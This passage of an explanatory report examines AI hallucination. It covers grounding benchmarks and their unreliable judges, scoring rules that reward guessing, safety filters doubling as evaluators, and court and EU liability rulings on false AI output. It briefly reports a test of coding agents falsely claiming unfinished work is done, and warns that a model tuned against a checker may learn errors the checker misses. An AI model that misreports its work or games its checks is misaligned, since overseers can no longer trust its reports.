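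The judges themselves are unreliable. Google tested them on 320 answers that people had labelled, 252 of them grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

If these error rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, because the judges would reject many of its good answers. The top grounding score, 74.2%, may therefore be close to the highest these judges would give, although Google sees considerable room for improvement in the scores. The error rates could differ for other models' answers, and some of the human labels are probably wrong.

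Changing the judges can also change a score substantially. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version of the test, almost 14 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the second. The preview may have been a slightly different model, but the new judges probably account for much of the gap.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, so the first version used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second version has no Anthropic judge, which could put Claude models at a disadvantage. Google and OpenAI models take the top four places, but GPT-5.1 and o3 score well below Claude Opus 4.5, so favouritism can't fully explain the ranking.

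### Giving credit for "I don't know"

FACTS Grounding scores an evasive answer zero, the same as an invented one. That is fair in this test because the document always contains enough to answer the request. It would be a bad rule for the bank's chatbot, which should sometimes reply that the fee list doesn't cover a charge. The bank therefore needs one set of test questions that can be answered from its documents and another set that can't, and it should count a refusal as a failure only in the first set.

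Kalai and colleagues criticize tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. They argue that adding hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing, so test makers should change how those benchmarks are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. On this view, adding a hallucination category to a filter does not change the chatbot's incentive to guess.

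Google's own recall test ranks models by the share of 2,104 factual questions they answer correctly, although *The FACTS Leaderboard* acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy under that measure. The "wrong" column in this table covers every answer not marked correct or declined, so it may include a few that the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
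| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast are almost tied on correct answers, but Grok 4 Fast gives more than four times as many wrong ones. Comparing them by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

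One remedy is to subtract k points for each wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right then gains from guessing only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is k = 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong, and at k = 9 the model needs to be more than 90% sure. Even a small penalty changes the ranking, since GPT-5 overtakes o3 once k exceeds about 0.13.

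A large penalty creates the opposite problem. With k = 9, every model in the table scores below zero, so a model that declined every question would rank first. The penalty should therefore reflect how serious a wrong answer would be in use.

Another way to stop models from scoring well by declining to answer is to require a minimum accuracy. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports results as of November 2026 from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. Among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4.2%.

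Rewarding cautious wording would be less effective, because models' hedging is a poor guide to their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. If a test rewarded hedges, a model could also raise its score by hedging every answer.

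### Hallucination in safety reports

One argument for classifying hallucination as a safety problem is that companies measure safety problems more seriously. They set thresholds that a model must meet before release, and they report incidents afterwards. Some developers now publish hallucination results alongside their safety results.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* lists hallucinations, which it measures as factual errors, alongside disallowed content and jailbreaks. OpenAI uses the hub's results as one part of its internal decisions about model safety, but that isn't the same as publishing a hallucination limit that would stop a release.

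Anthropic reports hallucination in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on honesty and hallucinations, in the same chapter as reckless actions by agents. The section separates several problems:

- factual hallucinations, with a further test in several languages
- false premises in the user's question
- MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it believes
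- input hallucinations, which concern the material given to the model

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that section, Anthropic's idea of honesty includes being truthful, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. Honesty in this sense suits a safety report better than accuracy does, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest.

In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic includes hallucination in the alignment assessment. The model did markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). Anthropic reports the two results separately, whereas a single alignment score could have hidden the increase in susceptibility.

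OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers a more specific kind of false statement, a coding agent's claim to have finished work it hasn't done. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent and found that Astra made such claims much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This test is more clearly a safety measure than a trivia test is, because people can't supervise an agent that falsely reports what it has done.

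These results are based on different definitions, so a reader can't compare OpenAI's rate of factual errors with Anthropic's results on false premises. A bank also couldn't tell from a low error rate on factual questions how often the model will depart from its fee list.

The safety label can also make an ordinary gain in knowledge look like a gain in safety. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers on Google's recall test fell from 34.9% to 22.2%. The fall came almost entirely from more correct answers. Of the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 5% and Gemini 3 Pro about 6%. Fewer errors are still good for users, but a company that presented the fall as evidence of safer behaviour would be overstating it.

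If the bank allowed a release whenever pooled violations were below 4%, it would reject the first version of its chatbot and approve the one with five times as many toxic answers. It could avoid this by setting separate limits for toxicity and groundedness, whatever it called the groundedness category.

Unlike benchmarks, incident reports record errors that had consequences. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Such counts grow with AI use as well as error rates, so the increase doesn't show that models became less reliable. The tracker also shows that people can record the consequences of errors without a filter vendor listing hallucination as a harm.

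### When the same checker filters and grades

Padhi and colleagues suggest using Granite Guardian both as a live filter and as an evaluator of finished answers. Each use is reasonable, but a bank that uses it for both on the same answers will get a meaningless result.

In the earlier example, the grounding checker passed 7,392 of 10,000 answers, and 96 of those 7,392 were ungrounded. If the bank runs the same checker on the passed answers at the same threshold, it will normally pass them all again. The measured error rate will be zero, while the true rate is 1.3%. A checker that missed more errors would also produce a measured rate of zero.

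A different checker doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the second one is also right 76% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. It would catch 73 of the 96 errors but wrongly flag 1,751 good answers, giving a measured error rate of 24.7%. If the bank knows the share of violations the checker catches (c) and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags (f), it can correct the measured rate r:

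true rate = (r − f) / (c − f)

Here that gives (0.2468 − 0.24) / (0.76 − 0.24), or 1.3%, the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the bank estimated f at 23% instead of 24%, it would get 3.2%, more than twice the true rate. The bank would need a very large set of human labels to know f that precisely.

Two checkers' mistakes are rarely independent, which is probably why Chen and colleagues' detector scored so much higher against another model's labels than against human labels. The problem gets worse if the bank also uses the checker's score to tune the chatbot, which may then learn to write the kinds of unsupported claims the checker misses.

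ToxicChat has a mild form of the same bias. Lin and colleagues treated messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless and left them out of the evaluation, then tested Perspective on the rest. Any toxic messages among those left out were therefore not counted as misses. The trial suggests that there were few of them, and Perspective still caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages it was tested on, so the bias didn't inflate its result much.

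The bank can get an unbiased error rate by having people label a random sample of the answers that customers received. A second checker is then useful for finding examples of what the filter misses. People would find about three errors in a random sample of 250 delivered answers, compared with about ten in 250 that the second checker had flagged.

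## Court rulings on false statements by AI systems

Some errors that filters miss lead to lawsuits. In May 2026 a German publisher won a court order against Google over false claims in an AI Overview. Several Americans have sued for defamation, and a Canadian airline had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's bad advice. None of these rulings depended on a grounding score, but the judges' reasons suggest when one might matter.

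### Google's overview about a Munich publisher

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to the name Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house. One AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as tricking people into subscriptions, and advised readers on what to do. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publisher.

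The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly and without a full trial.

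### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German courts have long given search engines some protection. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a company that only lists links to other people's pages is liable once someone has told it about an obvious violation, while a company that makes a statement itself is directly liable. Google argued that its overview only displayed information from third parties.

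The court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overview had also organised the material in its own way, answered the user's question and given advice. Google had introduced the AI system and alone could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

The judges also considered the effects of giving overviews the same protection as links. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the invented claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The older rulings had protected search engines because the internet would be hard to use without them, but people can find pages without an AI Overview.

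The court considered it entirely possible for Google to check the overview against its sources, at least by comparing the web pages with the statements based on them (paragraph 39). It added that Google could have done this without contacting the pages' owners, and that it failed to do so even after the complaints (paragraph 45).

This comparison is a groundedness check, although the court doesn't use the term. The judges didn't discuss how accurate such checks are or what it would cost to run one on every search. They also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the finding that the overview was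 Google's own statement.

### Why links and users' caution did not help

Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law that makes a publisher liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview is also complete in itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

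The overview carried no warning, so the court didn't have to decide whether a prominent one would have protected Google. Its reasoning suggests that a general notice wouldn't have helped much. The experiment by Warren and colleagues also suggests that a notice would have little effect, since a low-confidence label barely changed how accurate people thought an answer was.

### The appeal and the Berlin perfume case

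Google said on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Appeals against preliminary injunctions in Germany end at the higher regional courts, so the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, will have to settle the question in another case. Vetrugno points to an unfair competition case from Hamm, in which the higher regional court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

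Other courts had already taken a similar view. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication. That month, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour. A perfume company had complained about AI Overviews that named its brands and pointed users to cheaper "scent twins". The court found that Google, which doesn't sell perfume, had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, and that users would understand the text as a search aid based on other people's websites. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the two decisions.

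The rulings don't necessarily conflict, because trademark law and personality rights involve different legal questions. The overviews also differed in how well they were supported. In the Berlin case, each statement was backed by a link to a search result, whereas in the Munich case the most damaging claims had no support. SKW Schwarz concludes that the further an answer moves beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own statement.

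A grounding check might therefore help a company argue that an answer isn't its own statement. But the Munich court's other reasons, such as the overview giving advice and having its own structure, would also apply to a fully grounded overview.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In the best-known American ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had sued the company after ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, but ChatGPT invented the accusation. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length and identifies three grounds for the ruling.

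**No defamatory meaning.** A statement can defame someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT produced false statements and had seen repeated warnings about this. ChatGPT had also displayed a warning that it couldn't access the internet, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

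In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters couldn't show negligence because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was negligent. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how careful the company had been.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce hallucination, and Walters offered no expert to dispute this. The court counted those efforts, along with the warnings to users, as evidence against actual malice.

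Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the statement had not harmed him, and he couldn't claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked for a retraction.

Walters had tried to use the warnings as evidence against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading false information. But knowing that a system sometimes errs is different from knowing that a particular statement is false.

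Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size largely sets that practice. Smaller companies could struggle to meet the same standard.

### Lawsuits that began with a complaint

Later plaintiffs say they told the company about the falsehoods before suing. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the activist Robert Starbuck's lawsuit in a Delaware court. The case concerns 22 statements from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true.

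Starbuck complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023, and a Google employee emailed him about it. He also wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first statement on his list. If those letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible read them and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

The ruling doesn't establish that any of this happened. At this stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Judge Adams accepted for now a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people, although Google objected that an AI accused of constantly making things up is not a reliable source. She declined to follow *Walters* because that court had ruled after the two sides exchanged evidence. Without evidence of what warnings users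 saw, she could not decide whether the warnings protected Google.

In a similar federal case in Illinois, James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired a television series, says that a Google AI Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't say so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that he complained several times and that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI. He says that an overview repeated the claim in June 2026.

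Google argued that because AI Overviews carry disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't take them as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September the judge let part of the case continue, finding that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene, the plaintiff, filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and his allegations remain unproven.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims more concrete losses. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that none of the sources Google cited supported the claim, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

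The case then moved to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to return to state court. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert describes that request as still pending. If Wolf River counts as a private business rather than a public figure, it will probably have to prove only negligence, not actual malice. The cancelled contracts could also provide the evidence of damage that Walters lacked.

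Section 230, a US law, usually protects American websites when they host other people's statements. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why that protection doesn't extend to AI-generated content. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, and it accepted for the purposes of that motion that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore doesn't settle either point.

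### Air Canada's chatbot

The case closest to the example of the bank's fee list is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website where Air Canada stated that it didn't give the discount after travel.

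Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him wrong information, that he had reasonably relied on that information, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal ruled for him and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Munich court reached much the same conclusion about Google's links two years later.

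A grounding checker that compared the chatbot's answer with Air Canada's discount page would probably have flagged the answer. The tribunal didn't consider this possibility, but it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

### When the provider's care matters

German law allows an injunction against whoever causes an unlawful interference, regardless of fault, so the Munich judges didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. American defamation law requires fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who is suing.

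| Claim | Fault the claimant must show | Can careful checking defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction in Germany | None | No |
| Damages in Germany | Negligence or intent | Yes |
| Defamation of a private person in the US | Usually at least negligence | Yes |
| Defamation of a public figure in the US | Knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard | Yes |
| Negligent misrepresentation in Canada | Negligence | Yes |

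Even if Google had run an excellent grounding checker that missed the false claims, the publisher could still have obtained its injunction. Evidence of such a checker might have defeated an American lawsuit. The difference makes sense because an injunction stops a company from repeating a falsehood, whereas damages make it pay for what it has already done.

### What a grounding check would have caught in Munich

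The court examined the overview claim by claim, as many grounding checkers do. The third column below is an inference, since nobody ran a grounding checker in the case.

| Claim about the publisher | Support on the web | Verdict of a perfect grounding checker | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has links to certain other companies | None | Flag | Prohibited |
| It bills people after phone calls that never took place | Only in an article about another business | Flag | Prohibited |
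| It doesn't unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Possibly in anonymous customer reviews | Pass, if the source includes such reviews | Prohibited |
| It works with a debt collection agency | Not clear from the judgment | Unknown | Allowed |

The claim about phone calls would be a hard test for a real checker because the article describes much the same conduct but attributes it to a different company. A checker that measures text similarity could easily pass the claim, while an entailment model would have to detect the change of company to reject it.

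The claim about digital content shows why having supporting sources isn't enough. Because the claim damaged the publisher's reputation, Google had to show that it was probably true, and the court held that reviews by unknown people didn't show this. Google also couldn't present the claim as someone else's opinion, because the overview had reworded it. The judges noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked these statements.

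Google won on the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. Because that claim isn't particularly damaging, the publisher had to show it was false, and it didn't. An operator could follow the court's approach by setting a stricter grounding threshold for accusations against named people and companies.

### A grounding check as evidence of care

A company that runs a grounding check could use it to show that it took reasonable care. *Walters* gives this some support because the court counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination in the company's favour. The passages Goldman quotes don't mention grounding checks, so applying the ruling to such checks is an inference, though a fairly safe one. In Riehl's case, a check would have had no source text to compare with the answer if ChatGPT couldn't open the lawsuit he asked about.

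The same checks could also increase the legal risk for companies that don't use them. The Munich court found that Google could compare its overviews with their sources. An American plaintiff could use this kind of finding to help show what a reasonable publisher would do, which nobody had shown in Walters's case. Several vendors sell grounding checks, and some cost very little to run. No American ruling discussed here has accepted this argument.

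A defendant could reasonably respond that cheap checkers miss many unsupported claims, that stricter ones block many correct answers, and that the existence of a product doesn't prove every careful company would use it on every answer. The argument that a company should have checked is stronger after a complaint, when it needs to check only a few statements and can have an employee read the sources.

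Even then, deleting one answer may not be enough, because the model can produce the same falsehood in different words. The Munich court kept its injunction in place for this reason, even though the original text had disappeared. A safety filter could compare each new answer with a list of claims that the company knows to be false. An entailment model would match "he will never leave prison" to the claim that Keene is serving a life sentence. This use of a filter is also an inference, and none of these courts has required it.

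### A log as evidence of doubt

A filter that only logs its findings might give a very low grounding score to an overview that accuses a local builder of fraud, and users would still see the overview. The builder's lawyers could then present the score as proof that the company had reason to doubt the accusation. None of the rulings above deals with such a log, so its legal effect can only be inferred.

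A flag could matter for two reasons. Adams cites earlier case law under which evidence that a defendant knew of or suspected an error, but refused to acknowledge it, can support a finding of actual malice. A flag also concerns one particular answer, unlike the general warning that Walters relied on.

To prove that a company acted with actual malice, a plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication knew or suspected that it was false. An automatically logged score that no employee read would probably not meet this test, but a report that an engineer had read and discussed with colleagues might. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers and not to its engineers. The judge did not decide who counts as responsible for an AI system's output.

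The checker's accuracy also affects how much a flag proves. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that reckless disregard requires serious doubts about whether a statement is true. An employee who sees a flag has little reason for serious doubt if only 12% of flags are right, as in the earlier bank example, but ignoring a flag is much harder to defend if 80% are right. A more accurate checker therefore protects customers better, but its logs are also more incriminating.

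A company could also fairly say that many of its flagged statements were true, as Oumi's test of AI Overviews suggests. That defence would fail if somebody had complained about the particular flagged statement. A complaint with evidence, a low grounding score and a decision to leave the answer online would together make a strong case for actual malice.

Companies might respond by keeping no logs, but that is also risky. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice, although failing to investigate is not enough by itself. A company that switched off a working checker because it kept finding errors might have trouble explaining that decision. If the company instead blocked the answer or removed the flagged claim, the log would show that it had acted on its doubts.

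### Grounded answers that still defame

Thomas Germain only flattered himself in his blog post about an invented hot dog championship. If he had accused a rival contestant of cheating, Google's AI could have repeated the accusation accurately, and a grounding checker using the post as its source would have passed it.

The rival could still have a claim, because repeating someone else's false accusation can be unlawful in both Germany and the United States. A German court could order Google to stop even if Google was not at fault, and Google would have to show that the accusation was true. In the United States, the high grounding score might help Google, because it would show that the AI had not invented the accusation.

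How useful a grounding score would be as evidence of care depends on the source. Relying on a detailed report in a respected newspaper is usually reasonable, but relying on one unknown person's blog may not be, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A company would also need to show how it chose its sources and what it did when someone told it that one of them was wrong.

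## Product liability, regulation and accuracy claims

Most rulings on AI errors so far concern damaged reputations. A patient who takes an overdose because of a chatbot's answer would be claiming for physical injury instead. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective software, however careful they were. It covers products put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

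A chatbot that was already on the market stays under the old 1985 rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. An update that unexpectedly changes what the chatbot does and makes it more dangerous could count as a substantial modification.

### When software is defective

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a company's servers, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's system also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital could be liable for a chatbot it bought and branded. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds this software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so a developer who adds a free guard model to a hospital's chatbot takes on the risk that the guard fails.

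Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. According to its recitals (explanatory notes), the test is safety, not fitness for use. A chatbot that often gets film dates wrong is a poor product, but not a defective one in this sense. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, so a developer isn't automatically liable for using a grounding checker that ranks below the best ones.

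### Whether a wrong answer is a defect or only information

Under the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's recommendation of an overdose is also information, like a misprint in a medical handbook. The patient could reply that the software produced the recommendation while running and that nobody wrote it in advance. The recitals justify covering software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution".

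The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case about a newspaper in 2021, under the old rules. In *Krone-Verlag*, an Austrian health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

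A chatbot is harder to separate from its answers, because its function is to answer questions. The patient therefore seems to have the better argument, especially if the developer sold the software to answer medical questions. But no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot, and a judge could extend the newspaper ruling to one.

### A wrong dose and a wrong fee

Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Property that someone uses only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. According to the recitals, purely economic losses and invasions of privacy don't create liability by themselves. The table applies these limits to five errors, assuming the software is defective and caused the loss.

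| Error | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's chatbot recommends an overdose | Physical injury | Yes |
| An agent's mistaken tool call deletes family photos | Private data | Yes, for the cost of recovering them |
| The same call deletes a shop's accounts | Business data | No |
| A bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee | Money | No |
| A chatbot calls an innocent man a murderer | Reputation | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

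A bank customer who loses $20 because of an invented fee therefore has to bring another kind of claim, such as breach of contract or misrepresentation. The directive does not affect those claims.

The patient has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the saved answer, the version of the leaflet the chatbot used, the grounding score and the threshold. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

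If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A grounding log could therefore matter even if no employee read it. In an American defamation case, a low score might be evidence of what a company knew. Under the directive, the company's knowledge is irrelevant, but the score could be evidence that the chatbot's answer departed from the leaflet.

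Some common defences would be weak. A notice that answers may be wrong doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, although it would make the overdose answer acceptable under the AILuminate taxonomy. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the patient in its terms of use. A nurse's failure to check the dose before giving it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the patient's own carelessness can.

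A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to prove for hallucination, which researchers have documented for years. A developer also can't escape liability by showing that its chatbot became defective only after an update, if it controlled the update.

### Whether a safety label raises expectations

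Microsoft lists ungrounded answers in the same table of risks as hate and violence, and AWS calls its grounding check a safeguard. An injured patient could cite such documents to argue that users had a right to expect protection from invented doses. The EU's product liability directive supports this argument by making a product's presentation relevant to whether it is defective. It also requires courts to take into account any failure to prevent damage by a product whose very purpose is to prevent it, and gives a smoke alarm as an example.

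A vendor could reply that the test is what the public at large can expect, and few patients read a developer's settings page. It could also argue that listing a risk isn't a promise to eliminate it, and that punishing vendors for naming risks would encourage them to leave risks out. Finally, it could argue that a grounding checker that a bank uses for fees doesn't prevent "damage" as the directive defines it, because a wrong fee only costs money. This last argument wouldn't work for a filter that the vendor recommends for medicines.

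Listing hallucination as a harm category probably has little effect on liability by itself. A brochure that recommends the filter for checking doses, or a stated catch rate, is much better evidence of what users could expect. Leaving hallucination off the list wouldn't protect a company that supplies a hospital with a medical chatbot, since the public can expect the chatbot not to invent lethal doses, however its documentation classifies such errors.

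The maker of a component is liable only if the component made the whole product defective. A separate company that supplied the filter could therefore also argue that it is not liable, because the chatbot generated the made-up dose before the filter checked it. The patient could answer that the filter was meant to make the chatbot safe, so its failure made the chatbot defective, just as a faulty brake makes a car unsafe even though it does not make the car move. The filter's maker could still avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, which might include an outdated leaflet or a very lenient threshold.

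No court has ruled on any of this under the new directive, because it only covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

### How far member states have got

An EU directive normally applies to companies through national laws, and all 27 member states must have theirs for the Product Liability Directive in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no publicly known progress.

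*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law in October. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An Austrian patient may therefore have to rely for a while on the old rules, which leave it less clear whether software counts as a product.

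States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, with a few exceptions. Finland, for example, will keep manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use a less demanding test for when proof is too difficult, which the directive doesn't expressly allow.

### Accuracy duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent damage rather than compensate for it. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Providers must declare the level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Those metrics could be a grounding score, a rate of factual errors or something else, as long as they suit the system's purpose.

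The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment moved the deadline for the main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and another high-risk deadline to August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Some transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, when the authorities began enforcing the Act, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). For instance, a company must tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but this doesn't make the system's answers more accurate.

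The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including hiring, education and access to essential services. It includes a bank's system for assessing whether a person can repay a loan, but not a chatbot that quotes fees. A chatbot that recommends doses could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Once the duties apply, a breach could also help an injured patient's claim, because a court presumes a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that injury.

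The bank's customer gets little from either law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided on the idea.

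### A false murder conviction and the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate and to correct or erase errors without delay. A company can breach this duty without injuring anyone, so even a wrong date of birth can be a violation.

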